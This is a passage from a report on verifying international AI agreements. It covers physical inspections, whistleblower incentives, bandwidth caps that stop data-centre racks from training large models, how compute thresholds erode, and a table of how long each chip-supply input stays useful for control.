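They conclude that states could get around the chip and device layers until researchers make substantial progress, while the layers that depend on people could start almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They find that many ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often replace them. Their example data centre would have about 600 racks, which a small team could count in a day or two. Access is more a political problem than a technical one, because the inspected side has to let outsiders into buildings that contain trade secrets.

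Whistleblowers are the cheapest layer of verification. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office, 2026), but the House had not yet passed it. A secret training run would need engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but it is unknown how many would in a country that jails whistleblowers.

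### Limiting the links between chips

A more ambitious idea is to design data centres that can answer requests but can't train large models. Text takes up very little bandwidth, while training requires chips to exchange updates for billions or trillions of parameters. A low enough limit on the traffic in and out of each rack should therefore block large training runs while still letting the data centre answer requests.

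The 72-chip rack from the earlier example generates about 255,000 tokens a second, or about 1 MB per second, when it serves 2,170 short conversations. A limit of 10 MB per second would leave room for the users' prompts. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters would require each rack to receive about two numbers per parameter at every exchange. At 4 bits per number, this is 2 TB, which would take 2.3 days at that limit.

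Suppose the run uses 40 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which is about 635,000 steps. Google DeepMind's experiments left up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss, so the run would need at least 1,270 exchanges. The capped racks could manage only 43 in 100 days. No method that researchers have publicly shown could train a model this size across many of these racks.

The limit has to be extremely tight, though. A cap of 1 GB per second is 3,600 times below what the rack's outside ports can carry today, but it would still be too loose. An exchange would take about 33 minutes, so the racks could complete more than 4,000 in 100 days.

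A tight cap would also have drawbacks. Loading a new 2 TB model would take more than two days, and moving a long conversation's cache to another rack would take about 17 minutes, so operators couldn't process prompts in one rack and generate answers in another. Pictures and video need far more bandwidth than text.

The cap would stop large-scale pre-training inside the data centre, but the data centre could still contribute to training. A single uncapped rack running for a year at 30% of peak does about 3.4×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/150 of the compute in Grok 4's training run, and future racks will do more. Capped racks could also generate millions of attempts for reinforcement learning, or synthetic text for a model trained elsewhere, because they would only have to send text.

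No current accelerator has such a cap, so inspectors would have to seal existing network ports or wait for new designs. A cap is better suited to special inference data centres that members of an agreement build to share AI's benefits than to a rival's existing fleet.

### How fast the levers wear out

Better algorithms weaken every control that depends on a fixed threshold. If algorithms and chips kept improving at recent rates (2.5-fold and 1.4-fold a year), the power needed to match a given model would fall 3.5-fold a year. Matching the model from the 126-megawatt run would take 36 megawatts after one year, 10 after two and about 3 after three.

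The power needs of frontier training runs, by contrast, have been more than doubling each year, which makes the runs easier to find. An agreement to watch the most capable models can therefore remain practical long after a ban on a particular ability has become unenforceable. Baker and colleagues similarly think verification can't indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed capability level, and should instead provide time to understand new abilities and prepare defences. Rules that slow chip production could provide more time, at a high cost.

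Chips already sold would weaken a ban on new ones. If the total stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 125 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, about when the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline would fall if it became law this month. If production stopped completely then, the existing chips would still be enough for more than a thousand simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's.

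A register that covered only new chips would soon cover most of the world's computing. Untracked chips from before 2028 would make up 40% of the total at the end of 2028, 16% a year later and 6% at the end of 2030. But all 125 million of those chips, except any that break, would still exist, so a useful register has to include old chips from the start.

Spreading training across many sites mostly defeats satellite monitoring and limits on site size. It is less effective against a chip register and does not get around a refusal to sell chips. Controls applied close to chip manufacture should therefore remain effective longer than those applied at data centres.

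The table gives rough judgements as of December 2026. The last column shows how long each input could help stop or reveal a training run near the frontier if the governments concerned keep cooperating. Packaging has two figures, the first for withholding it and the second for counting chips on the packaging line.

| Input | Withholding it | Observing it | Years of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | Very effective, but little effect before 2028 | Easy, since there are only hundreds | 5 to 10 |
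| Leading-edge logic | Effective within months, apart from front companies | Fair, since most wafers go to other products | 5 to 8 |
| HBM | Effective once stockpiles run out | Good at three makers, if they count scrap | 3 to 5 |
| Packaging | Weak, since other suppliers can expand | Good, since finished AI chips pass through few lines | 1 to 2, or 5 |
| New accelerators | Effective against open buyers, weaker against smuggling and renting | Good with a register and location checks | 3 to 5 |
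| Accelerators already sold | Not possible without licences built into the chip | Poor without inspections | 2 to 4 |
| Links between chips | Possible only with sealed or redesigned hardware | Good with inspectors on site | 2 to 4 after installation |
| Electric power | Weak, since there are many ways to get it | Good for single sites above about 100 megawatts | 2 to 4 |
| Public text and algorithms | Not practical | Very poor | None |
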